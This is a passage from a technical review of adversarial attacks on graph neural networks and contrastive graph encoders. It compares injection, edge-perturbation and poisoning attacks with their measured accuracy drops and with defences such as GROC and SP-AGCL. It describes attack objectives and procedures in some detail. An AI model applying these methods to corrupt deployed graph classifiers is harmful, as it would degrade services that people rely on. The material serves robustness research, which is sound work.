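GraphSAGE, which averages over neighbours, resisted PEA far better than the other architectures. At 5% on Cora, it lost 3.1 points, while GCN lost 39.0 and GIN lost 50.3. When Kohli and Sikdar swapped the aggregation rules, the model that averaged was still the more resistant one. GIN lost 4.7 points with averaging, while GraphSAGE lost 49.3 with sums.

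They suggest that dividing by the total edge weight makes the faint injected edges count for less. That can't be the whole explanation, because under the budget formula an evenly spread $u_1$ gives each paper a total injected weight of about 5.8, more than the average degree of 4.9 that they report. The relay effect probably matters more. With a sum, an injected node collects and sends back the total of thousands of feature vectors, while with an average it can only send back a typical feature vector.

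Averaging gives much less protection once the injected nodes have features. When Kohli and Sikdar gave these nodes random positive values, scaled to the length of an average feature vector, GraphSAGE's loss on Cora rose to 54.5 points. With random values of both signs, the loss was only 3.2 points, probably because positive and negative values cancel out over 135 nodes.

Filtering nodes by feature similarity worked well against PEA. When the injected features were copied from random papers, a strict filter cut the accuracy loss at 5% on Cora to 0.4 points, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 86.9% to 83.5%. On graphs where all genuine edges are unweighted, rejecting edge weights other than 0 and 1 would stop the default version of PEA without lowering clean accuracy.

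### How GCIA uses a contrastive encoder

GCIA, an attack by Liu and colleagues, targets one node at a time. The attacker sees the nodes within two hops of the target, along with their features and edges. The attacker can also submit an altered graph and read the victim model's class probabilities for the target.

The attack has three parts. The first is a node encoder, a two-layer GCN that the attacker trains as in GRACE. The second is a reward predictor, a small neural network that maps the target's embedding to the victim's class probabilities and learns from the answers to earlier queries. The third is a generator that designs the fake nodes. Let $z$ be the target's clean embedding, $z'$ its embedding after injection, and $z^{(p)}$ its embedding in failed attempt $p$. Leaving aside a cap on the first term, the generator maximises

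$$\Big[\max_{c\ne y}F(z')_c-F(z')_y\Big]-s(z',z)-\sum_{p}s(z',z^{(p)}),$$

where $F$ is the reward predictor, $y$ the class the victim originally predicted and $s$ cosine similarity. The bracket rewards a wrong class overtaking the original one. The other terms push the embedding away from its clean position and from positions that have already failed. Before the first query there is nothing to train $F$ on, so the first attempt relies entirely on moving the embedding.

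The generator samples a fake node's initial features from the distribution of the known nodes' features. It improves them by gradient steps if they are continuous, or by flipping one value at a time if they are discrete. If the fake node is allowed only one edge, it links to the target. If more edges are allowed, the generator also tries edges to the target's neighbours in turn, keeps those that raise the objective most, and optimises the features again.

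With one fake node and one edge per target, GCIA made a supervised GCN misclassify these percentages of targets:

| Queries | Cora | CiteSeer | Pubmed | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 39.0 | 68.8 | 99.1 |
| 10 | 43.5 | 60.3 | 91.1 | 100 |

Reddit and Pubmed have continuous features, which give the attacker more freedom than Cora's word indicators. In this single-edge setting, Liu and colleagues report higher misclassification rates for GCIA than for G2A2C, by 7.9% on Cora and 22.0% on Pubmed. With three fake nodes of three edges each, however, G2A2C outperformed GCIA on Cora against GAT. Against GAT on Pubmed, the label-free first attempt became less effective as edges were added, perhaps because the attacker's encoder can't predict how GAT will weight them.

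### What each attacker has to know

| | PEA | GCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the victim | final vectors of all nodes | class probabilities of the target |
| Queries | one for the whole graph | one to ten per target in the main tests |
| Knowledge of the graph | its size and average degree | features and edges within two hops |
| True labels | none | none |
| Models to train | none | encoder and reward predictor |

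PEA needs every node's vector, which would be hard to get if the service only returned predicted classes. But some services compute embeddings once and pass them to separate teams or customers, who build their own classifiers on them. If the service publishes the embeddings, the attacker already has $Z$ and doesn't need to query the service. The service must still accept the new nodes and recompute the embeddings for the attack to take effect.

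PEA's objective contains no labels, classes or training loss, so an attacker could apply it unchanged to an encoder trained with Deep Graph Infomax, GRACE or GraphMAE. Kohli and Sikdar didn't test this. They trained all their victim models on the task itself, including those whose intermediate embeddings they attacked. In GCIA, the attacker uses a contrastive encoder, but the victims are ordinary supervised GNNs. Neither paper therefore measures how much accuracy a linear probe on a self-supervised encoder would lose under attack.

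Clipping could also weaken PEA on such an encoder. Self-supervised embeddings often mix positive and negative values, so clipping could remove up to half of the intended edges. If a victim instead returns log-probabilities, which are never positive, $u_1$ can have a single sign, and then no edges need clipping.

### When a large shift changes no predictions

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove that a linear probe keeps predicting class $y$ as long as the embedding's shift $\delta$ satisfies

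$$\|\delta\|_2<\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y-f_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2},$$

where $f_j$ is the score of class $j$ and $w_j$ its weight vector. Beyond that distance the prediction may or may not change. In the earlier example with two injected neighbours, the safe distance is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, yet even a shift of $(100,100)$ wouldn't change the class, because it raises both scores equally.

Nern and colleagues' experiments on image encoders show that the harm an attack does depends partly on the probe. With one encoder, attacks could shift the embeddings of CIFAR-10 images by 0.98 on average. Penalising large probe weights did not change this shift, but it reduced the rise in the probe's loss under attack from 0.74 to 0.46.

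Let $w$ be the unit vector along which the rows of $H$ have the largest total squared length. Substituting PEA's optimum, $B=\Delta u_1v^\top$, into the formula for the embedding change shows that node $i$ moves by $\Delta^2(h_i^\top w)\,w$, where $h_i$ is its row of $H$. The largest possible shift therefore stretches the embeddings along the direction in which they were already longest. If two classes lie on opposite sides of the origin along $w$, the stretch moves them further apart and fails to cause new probe errors.

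PEA still caused many errors in node classification, apparently by pushing all nodes towards the same class. When Kohli and Sikdar let it alter the normalised matrix $S$ directly in one test, accuracy on Cora fell to 27.7% and the F1 score averaged over the seven classes fell to 6.2%. A classifier that put every node in a class making up 27.7% of the test set would get the same two figures. The victims' final vectors in this test were class scores, so a shift shared by all nodes could favour one class directly. In a self-supervised embedding, though, the probe might barely use the longest direction.

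The graph classification tests are closer to that situation, because PEA shifted embeddings that the model still had to pool and classify. On two of the six datasets, IMDB-BINARY and MUTAG, a larger budget didn't always lower accuracy further. Kohli and Sikdar explain that a larger shift can add weight to the correct class. Liu and colleagues show a similar case in which GCIA's first attempt on a Cora node moved the node's embedding further than the second, but only the second changed the predicted class.

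An attacker with a few labels could narrow the gap by fitting a probe and running PEA on the probe's scores instead of the embeddings. Subtracting each node's average score across classes first would remove shifts that raise all classes equally. But PEA's objective squares every change, so it would still reward moves towards the correct class. GCIA's reward predictor can distinguish these from moves away from the correct class, but it needs extra queries.

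## Measured robustness of contrastive encoders and why they may be more exposed

An attacker could adapt TDGIA or AGIA to a frozen self-supervised encoder, but a limited search found no published experiment that does this with an encoder trained by DGI, GRACE, BGRL or GraphMAE. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor experiments come close, because they attach a fabricated node to each target of a contrastive encoder. But they measure how often the targets are classified into one chosen class, not how much a general injection attack would lower accuracy.

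*Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020), which introduced AFGSM, tests injected nodes on one unsupervised network embedding model and two GNNs. Unsupervised network embedding models, such as DeepWalk, usually don't train a GNN, so the result may not carry over to contrastive encoders. According to *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), GCIA uses contrastive learning only on the attacker's side, to reduce the number of queries it needs.

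The best measurements of contrastive encoders under attack therefore come from experiments that change edges.

### Attacking the encoder and probe together

Guerranti and colleagues freeze the encoder and the linear probe after training, then search for the edge changes that do the most harm to the probe's predictions. If $f_{\theta^*}$ is the trained encoder and $g_{\phi^*}$ the trained probe, the attacker solves

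$$\min_{\tilde A}\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(g_{\phi^*}(f_{\theta^*}(X,\tilde A))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde A-A\|_0\le 2\Delta,\quad \tilde A=\tilde A^\top,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is low when the predictions are wrong and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ. The limit is $2\Delta$ because each undirected edge takes up two entries of the matrix. In these experiments $\Delta$ is 5% of the edges. The attack is white-box and model-adapted, since gradients flow back through both the probe and the encoder under test. For comparison, the researchers train a GCN and a GIN with labels in the usual way and attack them with the same methods.

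The three optimised attacks are PGD, PR-BCD and GR-BCD, with random edge flips as a baseline. PGD treats every entry of the adjacency matrix as a number between 0 and 1, follows the gradient, and rounds the result at the end. This needs too much memory on a large graph such as ogbn-arxiv, whose matrix has about 29 billion entries. PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent) therefore works on a random block of entries at a time, keeps the useful ones and redraws the rest. GR-BCD, a greedy version, divides the budget over several steps and flips the most promising edges of a random block at each step.

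Each figure is an average over 15 runs with different initial weights, under the most damaging attack. On Cora, random flips lowered the accuracy of each of the four models by less than 2% of its original value, while PR-BCD lowered the GCN's by 23.5%. Testing with random flips alone would have made every model look robust. Guerranti and colleagues say the same of attacks on single nodes, such as Nettack, but their tables contain no Nettack results.

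### Relative accuracy drops

To compare models that start from different accuracies, Guerranti and colleagues use the relative accuracy drop,

$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}}.$$

Higher values mean less robustness. The first experiments test whole-graph classification. The graphs are proteins in PROTEINS and DD and molecules in NCI1. InfoGraph applies DGI's idea to whole graphs, matching the vectors of a graph's parts to the vector of the whole. GraphCL compares random views of a graph, made by dropping nodes, changing edges, masking features or sampling subgraphs. AD-GCL learns which edges to delete so that the view differs as much as possible from the original.

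| Model | Training | PROTEINS | NCI1 | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | labels | 8.04% | 54.59% | 87.57% |
| GIN | labels | 30.24% | 49.17% | 74.51% |
| InfoGraph | contrastive | 50.83% | 78.10% | 68.92% |
| GraphCL | contrastive | 38.89% | 55.94% | 75.34% |
| AD-GCL | contrastive | 64.28% | 80.01% | 61.71% |

On PROTEINS and NCI1, all three contrastive encoders lost more accuracy than either supervised model. The median NCI1 molecule has only about 29 bonds, so the attacker could change only one or two of them. AD-GCL's accuracy on NCI1 still fell from 71.79% to 14.35%, where guessing between the two classes would give about 50%.

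The pattern partly reverses on DD, where the supervised GCN was the least robust model, falling from 70.02% to 8.58%, and AD-GCL and InfoGraph were the most robust. DD's graphs are much larger, with a median of about 610 edges, so the attacker could make about 30 changes to each. Averaged over the three datasets, the relative drop exceeded the GCN's by 18.6 points for AD-GCL, 15.9 for InfoGraph and 6.7 for GraphCL, but the effect was not uniform across datasets.

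The second set of experiments classifies nodes:

| Model | Training | Cora | CiteSeer | Pubmed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | labels | 23.50% | 25.46% | 24.31% | 82.67% or 27.33% |
| DGI | contrastive | 9.08% | 7.47% | 5.23% | 11.45% |
| GraphCL | contrastive | 24.00% | 21.89% | 27.33% | 72.65% or 41.75% |
| GCA | contrastive | 22.08% | 27.51% | 27.80% | out of memory |

DGI had by far the smallest drop on all four datasets. On CiteSeer and Pubmed, it was more accurate under attack than the GCN was without an attack. GraphCL and GCA stayed within four points of the GCN on the three smaller graphs, sometimes above it and sometimes below.

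The two values for ogbn-arxiv come from the summary and the detailed results, which disagree. In the summary, GraphCL is more robust than the GCN, and Guerranti and colleagues conclude that contrastive models do better on this graph. In the detailed results, GraphCL is less robust than the GCN, and only DGI does better. The detailed results look more plausible because a supervised GCN normally scores a little over 71% on this dataset, and they give it a clean accuracy of 68.22%, compared with 52.39% in the summary.

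### Differences that have nothing to do with labels

Guerranti and colleagues took each model's architecture and settings from its original implementation without tuning them, so the models differ in much more than their training objective. On Cora, for example, the supervised GCN has two layers of 16 units, while DGI has one layer of 512. The features that an added edge brings in therefore spread one hop less far in DGI.

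GIN and GraphCL are one of the better-matched pairs, with the same depth, width, learning rate and number of training epochs on all three graph-level datasets. GraphCL's drop was larger than GIN's by 8.7 points on PROTEINS, 6.8 on NCI1 and 0.8 on DD. The gap on NCI1 is large compared with the variation between runs, but the gap on PROTEINS might not be. This comparison is the study's cleanest evidence that contrastive training makes an encoder less robust, and the effect is much smaller than the figures for InfoGraph and AD-GCL suggest.

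DGI and GraphCL also have the same depth, width and learning rate on Cora and CiteSeer, but DGI lost 9.08% and 7.47% while GraphCL lost 24.00% and 21.89%. DGI's single layer therefore can't explain its robustness. Guerranti and colleagues suggest that its training objective may be responsible, because DGI learns to tell the true graph from a corrupted one instead of matching two views. But InfoGraph has a similar objective and was among the least robust models on PROTEINS and NCI1. Unlike DGI, InfoGraph uses a GIN encoder and sums node vectors instead of averaging them. Kohli and Sikdar found that models that sum were much easier to attack with injected nodes than models that average, so the aggregation rule may matter here too.

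DGI might also look more robust than it is if the attacks work badly on it. An attack gives only an upper limit on a model's worst-case accuracy, and the optimised attacks were unreliable on some architectures. On NCI1, PGD lowered GIN's accuracy by 5.86%, while random flips lowered it by 28.37% and PR-BCD by 49.17%. The node-level experiments used only two optimised attacks, PR-BCD and GR-BCD.

The lack of tuning may have hurt the supervised baseline in particular. The GCN's clean accuracy on Cora was 77.57%, about four points lower than usual. Ngo and colleagues showed that tuning a victim model can change how often attacks on it succeed, usually for the worse on Cora and CiteSeer.

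All these attacks change only edges. Chen and colleagues' proof for undefended linearised GNNs implies that the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best edge attack with the same budget. If that also held for these encoders, the drops above would understate the damage from injection, but we still wouldn't know which encoder injection harms most.

### Comparisons under poisoning and random noise

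In *Self-Supervised Graph Learning via Spectral Bootstrapping and Laplacian-Based Augmentations*, Bini and Marchand-Maillet (2025) trained supervised and self-supervised models on poisoned versions of Cora. The strongest of their four attacks was Metattack, which flipped up to 20% of the edges. The table gives some of the models' accuracies (%) and the relative drops calculated from them.

| Model | No attack | 5% of edges | 20% of edges | Relative drop at 20% |
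|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised GCN | 81.34 | 50.29 | 31.04 | 61.8% |
| GCA | 83.67 | 58.25 | 49.25 | 41.1% |
| GRACE | 83.33 | 67.42 | 55.26 | 33.7% |
| BGRL | 83.63 | 70.23 | 60.42 | 27.8% |
| DGI | 82.34 | 71.42 | 63.93 | 22.4% |

Every self-supervised encoder in the study lost less than the supervised GCN, but this is limited evidence that training without labels protects against attack, because Metattack favours this result. As *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (2022) points out, Metattack's original target was a GCN trained end to end for node classification. It therefore attacks the supervised GCN directly and the other encoders only by transfer.

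That paper, which introduced CLGA, tests attacks on GCA and gives some idea of how much the transfer matters. CLGA did more damage than Metattack when 1% of Cora's edges were changed, but not at 5% or 10%. Metattack can therefore be a serious threat to a contrastive encoder, though it isn't always the most damaging attack. PGD and two other attacks transferred less well, and increasing their budgets didn't always lower accuracy further.

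One result in Bini and Marchand-Maillet also needs checking. DGI was more accurate under DICE, an attack that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, than it was without an attack. Its accuracy was 82.34% on the clean graph, 85.52% with 5% of the edges changed and 84.30% with 20% changed.

*ASPECT* (Li, Yang and Chen, 2026) compares contrastive encoders on six graphs, using Metattack on 10% of the edges and masking 10% of the feature values at random. The average relative drop was 9.11% for DGI, 10.03% for GRACE and 12.68% for GCA. DGI again did best, though less clearly, and on Pubmed it lost more than GRACE (9.5% against 7.9%). GCA's results ranged from a 25% drop on CiteSeer to a slight gain on Actor. The comparison includes no supervised model, so it doesn't show whether contrastive encoders are more exposed than supervised ones.

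DGI performed well under Metattack, which makes it less likely that its result in the study by Guerranti and colleagues was only a failure of the optimiser. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Metattack wasn't adapted to DGI either.

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRL-Safety, a benchmark that covers twelve methods and 25 datasets. It tests BGRL and GraphMAE alongside supervised GNNs, but only against random corruption. One test adds Gaussian noise to the features, and another deletes up to half of the edges. No test adds edges, and the benchmark excludes attacks optimised against the model. With half the edges deleted, average accuracy on four graphs was 71.7% for BGRL, 72.8% for GraphMAE and 73.7% for the supervised GAT. GAT lost only 1.5 points, while DeepWalk, which does not use node features, lost 9.6.

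These results are for missing or noisy data. Random edge flips on Cora also did little damage in Guerranti and colleagues' experiments, while optimised changes to the same number of edges did a great deal. GRL-Safety also pretrains BGRL and GraphMAE on a shared collection of nine graphs but trains the supervised GNNs directly on each test graph, so the models again differ in more than their use of labels.

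Another GRL-Safety test is indirectly relevant to injection. Guo and colleagues trained models on well-connected nodes and tested them on nodes with few edges, which attacks such as TDGIA tend to target. GraphMAE had the smallest average performance drop of the twelve methods, at 6.75 points. It is not yet known whether a model that performs well on nodes with few genuine neighbours also performs well when some neighbours are fabricated.

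### Training views delete edges but rarely add them

GRACE, GCA and AD-GCL create their views by deleting edges and never add any, so the encoder may learn to tolerate missing neighbours but not false ones.

The earlier example of an averaging encoder shows how different the two can be. Take a node with features $(1,0)$ and four neighbours with the same features. Deleting any of its edges leaves the embedding at $(1,0)$, so the two views match perfectly and training has nothing to correct. Adding one neighbour with features $(-1,1)$ moves the embedding to

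$$\frac{5\cdot(1,0)+(-1,1)}{6}\approx(0.67,\ 0.17).$$

On a graph with high homophily, deleting an edge removes one of several similar neighbours, while adding an edge can introduce a neighbour of any kind. The small performance losses in GRL-Safety's deletion test are consistent with this. Supervised GNNs also withstood the loss of half their edges, so contrastive training on deletions may protect against a change that does little harm anyway.

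Jovanović and colleagues changed GRACE to remove the edges whose removal most increased the contrastive loss, instead of random ones. Across five datasets, this improved accuracy under the strongest attack by zero to four points. Their most robust encoder also inserted edges during training, an approach that later methods develop. However, the study did not adapt its attacks to the encoders, so the gains might be smaller against adapted attacks.

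Other results don't fit this explanation. DGI's training never adds an edge, yet it was the most robust encoder in the node-level experiments of Guerranti and colleagues. Its shuffled graph does place nodes among unfamiliar neighbours, but the encoder learns to separate those nodes from the real ones, which could equally make it more sensitive to a false neighbour. InfoGraph doesn't alter edges and did badly on two of three datasets. GraphCL's views can include added edges, but on Cora it lost slightly more than GCA, whose views only delete them.

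The problem isn't specific to contrastive training, since neither ordinary supervised training of a GCN nor GraphMAE's masking includes added edges. But view-based methods explicitly reward insensitivity to whatever changes the views contain, which also gives developers an obvious place to introduce added edges. The lack of added edges in training should matter more for injection than for the attacks tested so far, because injection consists entirely of additions. An experiment could test this by comparing attacks limited to additions with attacks limited to deletions, at the same budget.

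### No labels show the encoder what to ignore

Supervised training can teach a model to ignore features that don't help with its task. An attacker who injects nodes then has to use features that the model relies on. A self-supervised encoder has to preserve whatever its objective rewards, such as details that distinguish one node from another, and an attacker might exploit any of these.

The linear probe does part of the same job, because it learns from labels and can give little weight to directions that don't separate the classes. For a one-layer encoder without a nonlinear function, the difference is small. The class scores are

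$$\hat A X\Theta W,$$

where $\hat A$ holds the GCN edge weights, $\Theta$ the encoder's weights and $W$ the probe's. Supervised training would choose the whole product $\Theta W$ from the labels. The probe can choose only $W$, but that may be enough to suppress many useless features. In a deep encoder, the probe can't undo what happened in earlier layers.

Training with labels also gives a GNN only limited control over how much each neighbour influences a node. A GCN's edge weights depend only on node degrees, so supervision can't teach it to ignore a particular neighbour. GAT can learn to do this, but TDGIA still greatly reduced the accuracy of an undefended GAT on Aminer's easy set.

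The results of Guerranti and colleagues partly fit the explanation. On the graph-level datasets, they trained the supervised models with labels for 80% of the graphs, and contrastive encoders did worse on two of the three. On Cora, the supervised GCN learned from only 140 labels and was about as vulnerable as GraphCL and GCA. Labels might improve robustness only when there are enough of them. But the third graph-level dataset, DD, had the same share of labels and gave the opposite result. The figures for ogbn-arxiv, where 80% of the nodes had labels, conflict and could fit either conclusion. The tasks and architectures also changed along with the number of labels.

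DGI was trained without labels but was far more robust than the GCN, which counts against a simple claim that missing labels increase exposure. If missing labels do increase exposure, they would also affect BGRL, GraphMAE and other encoders that don't use contrastive pairs. A researcher could test this by training one architecture with increasing numbers of labels and running an attack adapted to each version.

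### A frozen encoder cannot adjust

A deployed supervised model, like a pretrained encoder, normally has fixed weights during an evasion attack. Guerranti and colleagues kept the weights of their supervised GCN and GIN constant during the attack, so freezing at test time can't explain why contrastive encoders lost more on PROTEINS and NCI1.

Freezing the encoder could matter earlier, when a developer adapts it to a task. A developer who trains end to end could use methods such as FLAG to make every layer more robust, but if the encoder is frozen, only the probe can change. Nern and colleagues' image experiments suggest that changing the probe alone still helps somewhat.

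It could also matter after the developer discovers an attack. If the attack moved embeddings from two classes to the same point, refitting the probe can't separate them, but fine-tuning the encoder might. Refitting may be enough if the attack only shifted the two classes to separate new places.

Poisoning experiments don't support this explanation, because the encoder isn't frozen when it trains on the poisoned graph. In the study by Bini and Marchand-Maillet, self-supervised encoders trained this way lost less than the GCN, although Metattack's bias towards GCNs complicates that comparison. None of these studies tests the explanation directly by attacking the same encoder both frozen and fine-tuned. The limitation would apply to any frozen encoder, including one pretrained with labels, so it isn't specific to contrastive training.

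### Many tasks share one encoder

A self-supervised encoder can supply embeddings for several tasks at once, so one attack may damage all of them. Bojchevski and Günnemann attacked DeepWalk without choosing a particular task, noting that people use such embeddings for link prediction, community detection and visualisation as well as node classification. More recently, *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* reports that its attack, CLGA, harms both link prediction and node classification, and argues that Metattack, which uses the classification loss, can't be relied on to do both.

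Sharing an encoder across tasks increases the total harm, but it doesn't make the encoder less accurate on any single task. It therefore can't explain the drops that Guerranti and colleagues measured, each of which came from one probe on one task. An attack that harms one task may also leave another unaffected. Suppose a node's embedding is $(0.2,0.9)$, one probe uses the sign of the first coordinate, and another uses the sign of the second. A shift of $(-0.3,0)$ flips the first prediction but doesn't change the second. To flip both, the attacker needs a shift more than three times as long.

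Sharing an encoder may still make attacks easier. If many organisations use the same published encoder, an attacker can study its weights once and reuse the results against all of them, without training a surrogate encoder for each. The attacker would still have to guess at the probes and get the fabricated nodes into each organisation's graph.

This kind of exposure is the least specific to contrastive training. DeepWalk's embeddings have it without any GNN, and an encoder pretrained with labels would have it too if several tasks reused its output. Zero-shot graph models extend the sharing to new graphs, where developers apply them without further training.

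## Training and certifying contrastive encoders against added edges and nodes

If contrastive encoders are fragile because their training views delete edges but never add them, adding edges to the views should make the encoders more robust. Jovanović and colleagues tested this idea with GROC (Graph Robust Contrastive Learning), which builds on GRACE and inserts edges into the views. Some later methods train on views that an attack has altered. Another makes many copies of the graph, deletes edges at random from each, classifies the node in every copy, and takes a vote. This voting method comes with a guarantee, and its developers also tested it with injected nodes.

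### How GROC chooses edges to insert

GROC selects edges by the same logic as CLGA, but uses them to train the encoder. It changes each view in the ways that raise the contrastive loss most, then updates the encoder to lower that loss. One training step works as follows:

1. GROC picks a random batch of ten nodes, called anchors, and makes two views of the graph by masking features.
2. It lists candidate edges to add. Each candidate joins an anchor to a node that lies within two hops of another anchor but not within two hops of the first.
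3. It temporarily adds all the candidates with a tiny weight, computes the anchors' contrastive loss, and finds the gradient of the loss for every edge.
4. In each view, it removes the existing edges with the lowest gradients, inserts the candidates with the highest gradients at full weight, and discards the other candidates.
5. It computes the loss again on the altered views and updates the encoder.

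Working in batches keeps the list of candidates short. On Cora the list can't exceed 2,708 × 10 = 27,080 pairs, out of about 3.7 million in the graph. That could still be five times the number of real edges, so the candidates get a tiny weight in the third step. At full weight, the gradients would be computed on a graph made mostly of fake edges. The candidates also suit the loss, because an anchor's negatives are the other anchors. An edge into another anchor's surroundings tends to make the two anchors' vectors more alike, which the loss penalises.

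To see what inserting edges adds, Jovanović and colleagues compare GROC with GRACE-ADV, their version of GRACE that uses gradients to remove edges but inserts none. They use Nettack for evasion attacks, computing the changes on a supervised GCN. The table gives accuracy in per cent on all test nodes without an attack, and on the forty targeted nodes with two or five changes per target.

| Dataset | No attack, GRACE-ADV | No attack, GROC | Two changes, GRACE-ADV | Two changes, GROC | Five changes, GRACE-ADV | Five changes, GROC |
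|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.4 | 77.0 | 48.0 | 58.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| CiteSeer | 70.7 | 67.6 | 50.5 | 58.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Pubmed | 84.0 | 83.3 | 40.5 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 32.5 |
| Amazon Photo | 91.0 | 91.3 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| WikiCS | 79.2 | 77.5 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 44.3 | 47.1 |

GROC did better on all five datasets when Nettack made two changes per target, but with five changes the gain was large only on Cora, where GROC also lost the most clean accuracy, 5.4 points. With forty targets, one node changes a run's accuracy by 2.5 points, so the half-point differences mean little.

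This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of insertion, because GROC also trains in batches, so each anchor on Cora has 18 negatives instead of 5,414, and on three of the datasets it trains for far fewer epochs. Jovanović and colleagues suspect that having fewer negatives helps by itself, because the loss then puts more emphasis on matching a node's own two vectors. A version with batches but no insertion would show whether insertion adds anything beyond that.

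Jovanović and colleagues didn't test GROC against injected nodes or against an attack optimised for it. GROC inserts edges between existing nodes, so the encoder never trains on fabricated features, while an injected node can have feature values unlike any in the graph. GROC also takes about ten times as long to train as the other methods.

### Adversarial views and the loss of feature similarity

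ARIEL, another method based on GRACE, adds a complete attack to each training step. In, Yoon and Park (2023), in *Similarity Preserving Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning*, describe this kind of training in two parts. The procedure first searches for limited changes $\delta_A$ to the edges and $\delta_X$ to the features that push one view's vectors as far as possible from the other's:

$$\max_{\delta_A,\,\delta_X}\ \mathcal L\big(f(A_1+\delta_A,\,X_1+\delta_X),\ f(A_2,X_2)\big).$$

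The attacked view gives vectors $Z_{\mathrm{adv}}$. The encoder then minimises the usual contrastive loss plus a second term that matches the ordinary view to the attacked one:

$$\mathcal L(Z_1,Z_2)+\lambda_1\,\mathcal L(Z_1,Z_{\mathrm{adv}}).$$

ARIEL uses PGD for the search and adds a regularising term to keep training stable.

Yeonjun In and colleagues found that this kind of training makes an encoder more robust but also makes it lose information about which nodes have similar features. They list each node's ten most similar nodes by raw features and again by embedding, then measure how much the two lists overlap. On CiteSeer and a network of computer-science co-authors, an adversarially trained GRACE classified nodes more accurately than ordinary GRACE but had less overlap at every attack strength.

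Their analysis of a one-layer GCN without a nonlinear function suggests why. If an attack links node $i$ to a new neighbour $k$, the vector of $i$ moves by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i+1}}\left(\frac{Wx_k}{\sqrt{d_k+1}}-\alpha\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)\cup\{i\}}\frac{Wx_j}{\sqrt{d_i\,d_j}}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the degree of $i$, $W$ is the matrix of learned weights and $\alpha$ is a factor below 1. The shift is largest when $i$ has few edges and $k$ has very different features, so the attacked views mostly contain edges of this kind. Since a GCN can't learn to ignore a particular neighbour, it can reduce the shift only through $W$, by giving similar vectors to nodes with dissimilar features, and the embeddings then preserve less of the difference between them.

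To counter this, In and colleagues' method, SP-AGCL, adds a view that ignores the original edges and instead links each node to the nodes with the most similar features. A third loss term matches the ordinary view to this one. In the attacked view, SP-AGCL only deletes feature values, whereas earlier methods also add absent ones, which can create combinations that never occur in real data.

The table gives accuracy in per cent when Metattack changes 25% of the edges in an evasion or poisoning attack. The last row is for a version of GRACE that uses only each node's own features.

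| Encoder | Cora, no attack | Cora, evasion | Cora, poisoning | CiteSeer, no attack | CiteSeer, evasion | CiteSeer, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 82.1 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 74.9 | 62.3 | 61.2 |
| ARIEL | 80.9 | 53.2 | 52.8 | 76.7 | 63.6 | 62.7 |
| SP-AGCL | 83.9 | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 | 69.6 |
| GRACE, features only | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |

ARIEL's accuracy under attack was less than two points above GRACE's in every column, and its clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower on Cora but 1.8 points higher on CiteSeer. SP-AGCL did better under attack and had higher clean accuracy than GRACE on both graphs. But under evasion, with a quarter of the edges changed, the features-only encoder, which doesn't use the graph, beat all the others.

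In and colleagues also removed parts of SP-AGCL to see which ones mattered. With adversarial edge changes alone, accuracy under 25% poisoning was 50.6% on Cora and 55.3% on CiteSeer, no better than ordinary GRACE. Adding the similarity view raised these figures to 64.7% and 68.6%, so most of the protection against heavy poisoning came from the features.

A test with random edges is closer to injection because it only adds edges. After training, In and colleagues added as many fake edges as the graph already had. On Cora, accuracy was 64.1% for GRACE, 53.6% for ARIEL and 76.1% for SP-AGCL. On CiteSeer, ARIEL did better than GRACE (70.7% against 67.7%) and about as well as SP-AGCL (70.6%). ARIEL's result on Cora shows that training on attacked views can make an encoder less tolerant of random additions.

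In and colleagues tested neither method against injected nodes. For the citation networks, they used attacked graphs that other researchers had published, so those attacks weren't optimised for the encoders under test. Poisoning by injection could also undermine SP-AGCL's remedy, because a fabricated node that copies a target's features would be among the target's most similar nodes, and the similarity view would link the two.

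### Measuring robustness by mutual information

Researchers usually measure robustness by the accuracy of a classifier, which requires labels and a particular task. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Adversarially Robust Representation Learning on Graphs*, propose a measure that needs neither. It uses mutual information, $I(S;e(S))$, which is the amount that the embeddings $e(S)$ reveal about the graph $S$ from which the encoder $e$ computed them. Graph representation vulnerability (GRV) is the amount of this information that the worst attack can destroy:

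$$\mathrm{GRV}(e)=I(S;e(S))-\inf_{S'}\,I(S';e(S')).$$

Here $S'$ ranges over attacked graphs whose distribution is within a fixed distance of the clean distribution. A lower value means the encoder is more robust.

An encoder that gives every graph the same output has a GRV of zero and is useless, so Xu and colleagues don't simply minimise GRV. They maximise

$$I(S;e(S))-\lambda\max\{\mathrm{GRV}(e),\gamma\},$$

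which stops rewarding further robustness once GRV falls below $\gamma$. With $\lambda=1$, this amounts to a simple rule. While GRV is above $\gamma$, the encoder trains on the worst attacked graph that the procedure can find. Otherwise it trains on the clean graph. Computing mutual information exactly is intractable here, so the method estimates it with the discriminator from Deep Graph Infomax.

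Xu and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.5% over existing methods under attack. Almost all of it comes from community detection, where their method beat the best baseline by 45.8%. On node classification and link prediction, the improvement was 1.8% each. The method, which In and colleagues call DGI-ADV, scored 83.7% on clean Cora in their experiments but only 49.2% after Metattack changed 25% of the edges at test time, slightly below GRACE. It scored 70.7% when random additions doubled the number of edges.

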